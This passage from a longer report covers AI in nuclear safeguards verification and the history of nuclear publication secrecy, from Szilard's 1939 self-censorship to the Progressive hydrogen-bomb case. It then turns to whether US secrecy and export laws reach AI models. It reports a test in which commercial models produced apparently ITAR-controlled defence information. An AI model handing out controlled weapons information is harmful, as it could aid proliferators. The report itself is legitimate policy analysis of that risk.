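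The best measured gain comes from video surveillance. Inspectors in the European Union review thousands of hours of footage from nuclear sites. A new tool cut the number of events they had to examine closely at one stage of this work from 700 in six months to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, the European Commission's scientific service, says the tool still finds everything that matters, but gives no figure for missed events. Inspectors could spend the time saved on harder problems. But the cameras are at sites that governments have declared, so the tool cannot find a secret plant.

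To find a secret plant, analysts have to combine satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and news. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 outside experts, describes AI as already useful for picking out relevant public information. It also says that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a country. Montgomery mentions an earlier trial in which machine learning failed to spot known proliferation risks in news articles. Today's models are far better at analysing news, so that failure is weak evidence about them. False alarms remain a problem, however, because secret plants are so rare. A tool that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 industrial buildings would give analysts 1,000 false leads.

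Proliferators can also use AI to mislead inspectors. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns of AI-generated false information and manipulated satellite images. Inspectors can compare images from several sources, but that takes time. They are also constrained by money. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists AI analysis among the capabilities for which the agency is seeking resources, while companies already spend heavily on the general-purpose models that a proliferator could use.

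Better technology cannot make up for lost access, as Iran's case shows. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but had not let the agency inspect. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency did not know whether the plant held any nuclear material. In February, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan linked to its enriched uranium. Such images help a little, but they cannot show what the vehicles are carrying.

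In the model, D can only rise, but in Iran it fell sharply. The plant also fits neither of the model's two outcomes. Other governments know it exists, so it isn't undetected, but they cannot tell what Iran is doing there.

### What would turn the model into an estimate

An estimate would need scores with a clear meaning, so P and D could be replaced with a measurable quantity, such as the chance that a particular kind of secret plant stays hidden for a year. Historians and intelligence agencies could supply some of the evidence by establishing when each known programme began, when foreign governments first suspected it, and what gave it away. Allison and Herzog say it would be valuable to research how likely detection was when the two sides were evenly matched. Statistical methods could also allow for programmes that nobody has found, though with so few known cases the range of estimates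 would be wide.

Agencies could run blind trials to test whether AI improves detection. One team would hide evidence of an imaginary plant among real images and trade records, and another would search for it with and without AI. Agencies should report false alarms as well as successes. The IAEA workshop similarly recommended internal benchmarks for satellite image analysis under realistic conditions. Agencies could also test new tools on the records available before a past discovery, provided the AI had not been trained on later reports of it.

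The useful measure of AI's help to proliferators is how much it reduces the things that expose a programme, such as staff, foreign purchases and time. Bajema and Zarka recommend establishing a baseline and testing many models frequently for uplift. Civilian engineering projects could provide some of this evidence without involving weapons work. A trial might ask two teams, one with AI and one without, to get an unfamiliar industrial process running, then compare how many specialists and outside orders each team needed.

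The effect of easier concealment on governments' intentions would be the hardest to measure. No experiment can test it, and leaders rarely leave records of decisions not to build a bomb. Interviews and archives from countries that considered a weapon and stopped, such as Sweden, might show how much the fear of discovery mattered. Until there is better evidence, the attempt rate should stay expressed as a range, and the 1.44 should be read as the result of one assumption about how governments would behave.

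## How has the publication of nuclear science been controlled, and did it work?

Scientists and governments have tried since 1939 to keep parts of nuclear science out of print. A few of these attempts probably delayed a rival by months or years, while others drew attention to the information they were meant to hide. The controls have ranged from a private agreement among physicists to a federal injunction against a magazine, but most research has not been subject to any of them.

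### The physicists' silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, tried to restrict nuclear information years before there was much to keep secret. In the mid-1930s he patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He also proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists suspected Szilard of wanting the patent for the money and thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

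News of uranium fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. If each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and a reactor or a bomb might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

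On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter that Weart summarises was more tentative. Szilard wrote that some physicists in New York were considering restrictions and that he would send a cable if they agreed on any. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his fission research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French group published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

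By then German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard's friends organised quickly. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would hold the papers back. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, the main American groups agreed to wait, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Only the French had not joined, and in early April Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

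Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter in an American journal, submitted before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart, who used the French team's papers and interviewed one of its members, gives several more reasons. Joliot believed in open science. His group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and it expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart's account is more convincing, because Szilard explained to the French that the American letter concerned a harmless side effect, and they still decided to publish.

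Their next paper, on 22 April, estimated how many neutrons each fission releases and persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research, and the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously. That probably overstates what the plan could have kept secret. It might have hidden the measurements for a while, but the idea of a bomb was already in the newspapers, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a historical article, describes it as common knowledge in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer.

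Self-censorship worked better a year later. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium without realising that it was a step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, a body of leading American scientists, and he used his position to set up a review committee. Journal editors sent Breit papers that might be sensitive, he posted them to a few colleagues, and the group told the editors which ones to hold back. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

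Breit also addressed one of Joliot's worries by promising that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had gone further and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who had no reputation yet and gave up the most by staying silent. Smyth reports "complete cooperation" and says the arrangement still nominally existed in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and had few papers to submit.

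### What the silence hid and what it gave away

The best evidence that secrecy delayed Germany's nuclear work concerns graphite, a form of carbon. Graphite is useful for slowing the neutrons in a reactor only if it absorbs very few of them. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed extremely few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later wrongly concluded from their own measurement that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and switched to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

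This depended on luck, because the secret was valuable only as long as the Germans got the measurement wrong. A correct figure would not necessarily have given Germany a bomb, which would also have needed an enormous industrial effort. But publishing the paper would have corrected an error that kept Germany on a slower path for years, and withholding it barely hindered the Americans, who shared the figure among themselves.

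Readers could also infer secret work from the missing papers. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the air force, he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin that April to urge him to start a Soviet one.

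A review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books is cautious about how much the letter achieved, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says that Stalin may never have seen it. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross, a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible. It also had information about German work. These reports were probably more important than the letter. The silence did reveal the American project to an alert physicist, but there is no good evidence that the Soviet programme would have started later without it.

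Flerov's inference was not difficult. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship, and that the Physical Review now came out once a month instead of twice for lack of new, nonsecret research. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, which could have disguised the gap, but it could not make physicists write papers once they had gone to work on weapons. The silence revealed only that the Americans were taking fission seriously. It still hid the graphite result, which would have been much more useful to a reactor builder, so the physicists gained more from secrecy than they lost.

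### The Smyth Report

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a book about how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it while the work was still secret. Smyth later recalled that President Truman made the final decision to release it, and that the intended title was "Atomic Bombs". The first printing omitted that title for secrecy, so the book came out under its subtitle.

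Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman agreed on what the Smyth Report could include. They allowed facts that readers needed to understand the project, that others already knew or could deduce, or that did not matter for making bombs. The report therefore described the basic physics, the secret laboratories and the general methods of producing fissile material, but left out most engineering detail. *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, by the physicist von Hippel, says they judged that basic science and the outlines of huge industrial plants would be impossible to hide. The scientists wanted citizens to be able to discuss the bomb, while Groves wanted to mark the limit of what people could discuss. He warned in the preface of severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more.

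Critics at the time thought this was backwards. For someone choosing between several expensive methods, the most valuable fact may be which ones worked, and engineers tend to work out the details once they have chosen the right method. The Soviet Union quickly published a careful Russian translation, and according to the review of Holloway's book, the report was among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between approaches.

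Von Hippel replies that foreign programmes found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Soviet designers also got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, so the report may have added little for them. A country with no spies at Los Alamos would have gained more from it. The report probably saved such countries some exploratory work, but they still needed the reactors and enrichment plants it described.

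### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb

The law that followed was much stricter than the book. The bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was fairly liberal at first and had a section called "Dissemination of Information". In February 1946, while Congress was debating it, news broke that a Soviet defector in Canada had exposed a spy ring, and Groves revealed in a closed session that a British physicist had passed on information about the Manhattan Project. Congress renamed the section "Control of Information". The act also created the category of Restricted Data, which covers information on using fissile material for energy as well as information on weapons.

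Restricted Data is born secret, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this arrangement while opening civilian nuclear power to private companies. Zhang and Henderson explain that it is illegal to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

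The hydrogen bomb is a good test of this secrecy because spies gave the Soviet Union little help with it. Fuchs reported on one early meeting he had attended, but the ideas discussed there turned out to be misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Soviet team still tested a weapon of its own design in 1953 and one with features similar to the American design in November 1955, three years after the first American test. Secrecy may therefore have given the United States a lead of a few years over a rival with excellent physicists and almost unlimited state support. It could well have delayed weaker countries for longer, but few of them were trying to build hydrogen bombs, so their failure to do so is not evidence that secrecy stopped them.

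*Keep it Secret, Keep it Safe*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reviews six known or alleged breaches of nuclear secrecy since the 1990s. None involved a journal or magazine article, so preventing publication would not have stopped them. Most involved people with access to secrets, such as Jonathan Toebbe, a naval engineer who smuggled out papers on submarine propulsion over several years and tried to sell them to Brazil. Brazil told the FBI, and Toebbe was sentenced to 19 years in prison and his wife Diana to 21. China separately obtained design information about an American warhead, and how it did so is still not publicly known.

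### Atoms for Peace and the centrifuge

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States hoped to win friends, create a market for its reactors and influence how other countries used them. At a large conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists presented previously secret reactor research. French chemists described how they separated plutonium from used fuel, and other countries released similar work. Soviet and Western physicists met in person after years of isolation, and the two sides later cooperated on fusion power research, which both had kept highly secret.

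These releases helped train nuclear scientists all over the world, some of whom went on to make weapons. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Indian engineers had separated the plutonium in a plant they built after the chemistry became public. The published chemistry must have made this easier, but so did training abroad, and neither would have been much use without the reactor. Atoms for Peace is therefore better evidence about the risks of exporting equipment and expertise along with papers than about the risks of papers alone.

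Centrifuge research, by contrast, went from open to secret. In the late 1950s an engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union rebuilt a simple and effective one in unclassified research at an American university. The United States recognised that such a machine could help small countries make nuclear weapons. In 1960 it classified further work and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same.

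By then other laboratories knew that a fairly simple centrifuge worked, and the late classification clearly did not prevent the spread that Kemp documented. It may have protected improved designs for longer, though not from A.Q. Khan. Like the physicists in 1939, the officials acted only after the most important result had come out.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 the editors of The Progressive, a left-wing American monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on nuclear secrecy. They hoped that demystifying the weapons would encourage public debate and help disarmament. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, and interviewing employees, usually telling them who he was and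 why he was asking. He had no security clearance and never saw classified weapons documents, though some of the people he met may have let secrets slip. The department classified some of his questions about plutonium production after a congressman sent them in.

A draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had for years challenged his students to design a hydrogen bomb, though none had succeeded. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the government. The editors then sent the government a final version for comment. Officials told them it contained Restricted Data and, when the editors still intended to publish, went to court in March 1979.

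The government conceded that some of the information in the article was public, but argued that its core had never been published. It turned the compilation problem into a legal argument, saying that the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The magazine replied that everything came from public sources, that other countries could find it too, and that the constitutional guarantee of a free press did not allow censorship based on conjecture.

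Judge Robert Warren had to decide largely from conflicting written statements by experts. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, told the court that the design ideas in the article were not in the public literature. A scientist at Argonne National Laboratory said any competent physicist could work them out from a published encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, also disputed the government's claims. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because the conditions would have limited what they could write. As a result, they could not attend the secret hearing, and their lawyers could not tell them what had happened there.

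In his opinion of 28 March, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He asked whether it was a do-it-yourself guide and answered "Probably not", since a hydrogen bomb also takes large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example was the French work of 1939, in which Joliot's team left an elementary idea out of its calculation and, according to Warren, no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

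Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, which a later court or legislature could repair, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, which nobody could repair. He urged the parties to try mediation, then granted the injunction because of this "disparity of risk". As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

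Warren's argument about blind alleys is the better of the two. The Office of Technology Assessment later expected foreign weapon scientists to help a programme in much the same way. His argument from disparity is much weaker, because he compared how bad the outcomes were but said little about how likely they were. A court could use that reasoning to suppress almost any technical fact about nuclear weapons, however little it would help anyone.

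The case also weakened the secrecy it was meant to protect. In April a group of Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's statements in court had effectively confirmed that Morland's design was right. Until then a reader could have taken it for an amateur's guess. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

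Meanwhile a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two reports with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of a government library. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. The government said it had declassified the reports by accident, and in June Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put them in the public domain. He classified that ruling, and the magazine's editors were not allowed to read it.

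The case ended because of a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. In August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy describing what he had deduced from public sources, including a design of his own, and sent copies to newspapers. He had not seen Morland's article. The government got an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to print the letter, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on 16 September. The government then dropped its cases as pointless, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive printed the article in its November issue.

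The injunction had lasted six months. It is hard to say how well the secret had been protected before that. Rathjens's students had tried and failed for years to work it out, which supports Bethe's view that the literature did not reveal the answer. Yet Morland and Hansen, who had little formal training in physics, both got close enough to alarm the government, within months of each other. Morland had talked to many people inside the weapons complex, and Hansen had been collecting documents for years, so persistence and contacts may have mattered more than a physics degree. No one seems to have shown that a country built a hydrogen bomb faster because of either text, although a government that had used them would probably not say so.

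Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether a person can lawfully publish Restricted Data that they worked out from public facts, or on whether the Atomic Energy Act covers publishing at all. The Act forbids people to "communicate, transmit or disclose" the data, which Warren took to include printing it in a magazine. The lawyer James Goodale argued in the New York Law Journal that this wording closely resembled that of the Espionage Act, and that a judge in the Pentagon Papers case had found that Congress did not intend the Espionage Act to cover publication.

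The dispute also left unclear what "reason to believe" means. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was convinced that publication would benefit the country. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren seemed to infer the required state of mind from the danger of the article itself, which would make sincere good intentions a poor defence. Warren's opinion does not bind other courts. The criminal penalties also went untested, because the Justice Department announced in 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

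### Why most research stays free

In the early 1980s, American officials worried more broadly that the Soviet Union was getting militarily useful technology from open American science. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities were responsible for very little of this transfer and that new restrictions would do more harm than good. In September 1985, President Reagan signed NSDD-189, a directive that is still the basic US policy. Under it, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted".

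Fundamental research here means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work. Officials therefore cannot block an unclassified, federally funded paper as too sensitive unless a statute allows it. The Atomic Energy Act is such a statute, so the directive did not lift the controls on Restricted Data.

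This rule is attractive because researchers usually know in advance whether they may publish. Its weakness is that it depends on how scientists normally treat a result, not on how much the result would help someone build a weapon. A hundred papers can each qualify as fundamental research and still reveal something sensitive when combined. Only the born-secret doctrine covers such combinations, and the government abandoned its one attempt to enforce that doctrine against a magazine.

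Rules on helping foreign nuclear programmes make similar exceptions. The US Energy Department's regulations, 10 CFR Part 810, require authorisation for many kinds of nuclear assistance to other countries but exempt publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, exempt technology "in the public domain" and basic scientific research. Their research exemption is narrower than the American one because it does not cover work aimed mainly at a practical goal. The guidelines are legally binding only through each member's own laws.

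Under these rules, a professor can publish a paper on reactor materials that engineers in any country may read, but might need permission to spend a month showing those engineers how to apply it. This distinction fits the history of weapons programmes, in which personal help was often worth more than documents. CSIS also describes the case of Allen Ho, who for nearly 20 years recruited American nuclear experts to do paid work of this kind for a Chinese nuclear company without government authorisation. He received a two-year prison sentence.

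The export rules and the secrecy law also treat leaks differently. Under the export rules, the test is whether the public can freely get the information. Under the secrecy law, Restricted Data can remain secret even when it is on a library shelf, as Warren ruled in 1979. Someone who repeats a published weapon secret could therefore comply with the export rules and still break the secrecy law.

### Screening students

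Some governments try to control who learns nuclear science instead of what scientists publish. Since 2007 Britain has required many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get a security certificate before they start. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to keep Iranians from receiving specialised teaching that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities. A 2012 US law denies visas to Iranians who want to study for a career in Iran's nuclear or energy sectors.

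The case for screening students is reasonable, since South Africa's programme drew heavily on training abroad. But there is little public evidence on how well screening works. Officials can count the students they reject, but they cannot know what those students would have done if admitted. A rejected student may also find a place at a university in a country that does not screen applicants.

Khan's career illustrates how hard the task is. He came to Europe in the 1960s, studied metallurgy in West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, and got access to centrifuge plans only later, through a job with a Dutch engineering firm. Pakistan had no bomb programme when he arrived, so even a careful check would have found little reason to turn him away. Stricter control over who could see the plans would have been much more useful.

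Screening by nationality also affects many people who have no connection with weapons. The Dutch government barred Iranians from certain courses and nuclear facilities, and in 2012 the country's Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. Individual checks are fairer, but they need officials who understand the research and can judge what an applicant might do with it ten years later.

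### Trying to take information back

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb that Scientific American was about to publish. The article was by Bethe, the physicist who later supported the government against The Progressive. The magazine reluctantly stopped the presses, changed the text and burned 3,000 printed copies. This apparently worked, because the copies were still with the publisher and the editors cooperated.

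An attempt to withdraw one sentence of the Smyth Report failed. The first version, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the wartime reactors from working. The Princeton edition of September 1945 left that sentence out, though the British edition kept it. The Russian translation mainly followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word, so the translators had evidently compared that edition with the first version. An American physicist who studied the translation in 1948 concluded that the Soviets had noticed what officials hoped they would overlook.

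The internet made such mistakes much harder to correct. In March 2006 the US government began posting many documents captured in Iraq on a public website. Republicans in Congress had pressed for this, hoping that volunteers would find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons that overworked government translators had missed. That autumn the government added papers on Iraq's nuclear weapons research from before the 1991 war. Experts warned that some of them contained information that was not public elsewhere, and international inspectors were alarmed. In 2002 the UN had withheld similar material even from most members of the Security Council.

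The government shut the site down in early November 2006, after The New York Times asked about the experts' concerns. By then the nuclear papers had been online for weeks, and officials had no way to find or destroy copies other people had made. The withdrawal was probably still worthwhile, since it kept later visitors from finding the papers by chance. But it also made international news, so anyone who had already downloaded the collection now knew it was worth searching.

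## Do secrecy and export laws cover what an AI model knows and writes?

US secrecy law is broad enough to cover some of what an AI model might write about nuclear weapons, and possibly the model itself, but this is untested. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether a model can disclose Restricted Data, and neither the Department of Energy nor the federal centre that evaluates AI models had published guidance on the question. Export law is also hard to apply to AI models, though the US government first tried to do so in June 2026.

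### When an answer could break the secrecy law

The main argument for applying the Atomic Energy Act to AI comes from Zhang and Henderson, a graduate student and a professor at Princeton. They argue that under the born-secret doctrine, weapon instructions would still be secret even if a model wrote them from public documents. They see a "high chance" that the law would treat it as communicating Restricted Data if a model combined public ideas in a revealing new way, as the government said Morland's article did. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

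The Act could apply to the company behind a closed model even if the model itself is not a person and cannot commit a crime. The Act's definition of a person includes corporations, and the company runs the program and sends the answer. A court could treat that answer as the company's own communication, as it would a letter from an automated mailing system. It is less clear whether the company had the information before the model wrote it. The editors of The Progressive had read Morland's article, whereas an AI company's staff may never see the model's answer. With an open-weight model, the user runs the program, so a case against the developer would have to rest on the release of the model.

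### What a developer had reason to believe

To convict a developer under the Act, the government would also have to prove that the developer intended to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or had "reason to believe" that this would happen.

AI companies have made public statements that a prosecutor might quote. In October 2024 Anthropic cited its earlier warning that models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and said it now believed such risks were substantially closer. Zhang and Henderson think statements like this would help the government. If a judge inferred "reason to believe" from the danger itself, as Warren seemed to, the government would mainly have to show that the model had revealed something dangerous, and the company's warnings would make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know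 the risk.

This seems the weakest step in their argument. The Act requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used harmfully, and a general warning about future models is weak evidence about one answer to one user. The evidence would be much stronger if a company had seen the model reveal weapon information in a test and released it without a fix, or if a user had explained what the information was for and the company's own classifier had flagged the conversation. Treating warnings as evidence of guilt would also give companies a reason to test and publish less.

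However, the government can use the Act without prosecuting anyone. It seems more likely to seek an injunction like the one in 1979, or threaten to seek one, than to put an AI company on criminal trial.

### Could the model itself be secret?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if an open model's weights contain nuclear secrets that the public can retrieve, the weights, or perhaps only those responsible for that information, might be born secret from the moment training put it there. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and can filter its answers, they think the answers might be secret but not the model.

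The distinction makes practical sense, because a company can improve a filter but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. It fits the born-secret doctrine less well, because a secret document remains secret even when it is locked away. If an open model's weights contain Restricted Data, the same weights on a private server contain it too, and the filter affects only whether the company passes it on. Employees without security clearances would then be handling secret data every day. Few officials would want that result, which is a reason to doubt that the doctrine fits model weights at all.

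Secret information in a model would also be hard to isolate. It is usually spread across many weights that serve other purposes too, so a court could not simply order the developer to remove a few of them. The 1979 order stopped one article, but an order against a whole model would block its use for medicine, programming and everything else.

Another difficulty is that a model may be able to work out a secret it has never stored. Its weights then contain an ability to reason about physics, which nobody considers classified when a physicist has it. Zhang and Henderson partly recognise this problem, since they want the government to evaluate both open models that may contain nuclear information and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research. Their theory about weights works much better for a model that has memorised a leaked document than for one that is good at science.

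### How a court might respond

The Progressive ruling binds no other court, and free-speech law has changed since 1979 in ways that help both sides. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, which would help a developer. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let the government punish people who gave training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. But that ruling concerned help coordinated with a group, and a company that releases a model to everyone isn't coordinating with anyone.

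Courts have not settled whether a model's output or weights count as speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. These might resemble the protections in the Supreme Court's old film censorship cases, which required censors to decide promptly and gave distributors quick access to a judge. Courts would probably be more likely to uphold a narrow order to block a particular kind of answer than a ban on a general-purpose model.

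Even a company that wants to obey the law may not be able to tell whether it has broken it. The guides that define which details are secret are often secret themselves, so a developer without cleared staff cannot check a model's suspicious answer against them. The developer could ask the Department of Energy whether the answer contains secrets, but a yes would confirm that the answer was correct. Argonne scientists complained about this problem in 1979.

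The Department of Energy has the legal power to settle this question, because the Atomic Energy Act gives it authority over Restricted Data across the whole government. It used that authority on private research in 2001, when it classified parts of SILEX, a privately developed laser enrichment process. The last overhaul of its main rule on classifying such data (Department of Energy, 2018) took effect in January 2019, well before ChatGPT was released.

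Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models. They point out that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, such as Anthropic with its NNSA partnership, but not for the smaller developers that will reach similar abilities later. But publishing detailed thresholds could reveal which facts are sensitive. It would be much less risky to publish a procedure that covers which developers should come forward and how quickly they will get a decision.

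### Export rules and models trained on published work

Export rules exempt published information, but Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this exemption doesn't settle whether the rules apply to a model trained largely on the public web. The article considers two sets of US rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for defence technology and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for dual-use technology. Both control technical information based on its content, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

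The article's best argument is that a model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce controlled information that nobody has published. The exemption for published information covers those facts but may not cover the result. Some training data may not qualify as published either, because the ITAR defines publication more strictly than the EAR and recognises only certain channels, such as bookshops and libraries. The article also argues that a private reply to one user is not publication. That is true, but it matters only when the reply contains something new, because a model that repeats a page from a library textbook is still repeating published information.

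The Law Reform Institute, which did the research behind the article, tested models from four leading American developers with help from a former government export specialist. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled in at least one category of defence article, and the testers used no tricks to get around the safeguards. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. It has also not named the categories, so the test shows nothing specific about nuclear technology.

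A Just Security article argues that the company running the model is the exporter when such an answer goes to a user abroad. Civil liability under these rules is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. But whether a licence is needed depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Classifying one piece of technical information can also take an expert hours. A company that blocked every subject on the control lists would make its model useless for much ordinary engineering. The article therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones elsewhere. Nuclear weapons would be an obvious candidate for the strict expectations.

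The Energy Department's Part 810 rules raise a similar problem because they treat personal assistance more strictly than publication. A model that explains a published paper does roughly what the paper does, but one that spends a week diagnosing faults in a foreign enrichment plant is doing something much closer to a consultant's work. The exemption for published information fits that kind of help badly, but the department has not said publicly how it would treat it.

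### Is using a model an export?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government was concerned about cyberattacks, not nuclear weapons. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

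Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the law probably does not support the order. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released." A user who types a question never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But an expert could also work out much of a finished program's source code, and the rules still do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

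The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that each answer might be controlled technology if it contains the information necessary to make a controlled item. This theory fits nuclear weapons much better than an order against a whole model does, because it targets the dangerous answer, which the user plainly receives. The June order did not rely on this theory. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, partly on the ground that access to a model is not a release.

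Two weeks after the order, the government let a list of trusted companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this did not settle whether access counts as an export. Officials should also have expected that restricting one company's closed model could push users towards models that nobody can monitor. Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as available to anyone across borders.

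### Extending the Wassenaar Arrangement

Allison and Herzog propose extending the Wassenaar Arrangement to cover open-weight models that users could adapt for nuclear proliferation. Through the Arrangement, 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology.

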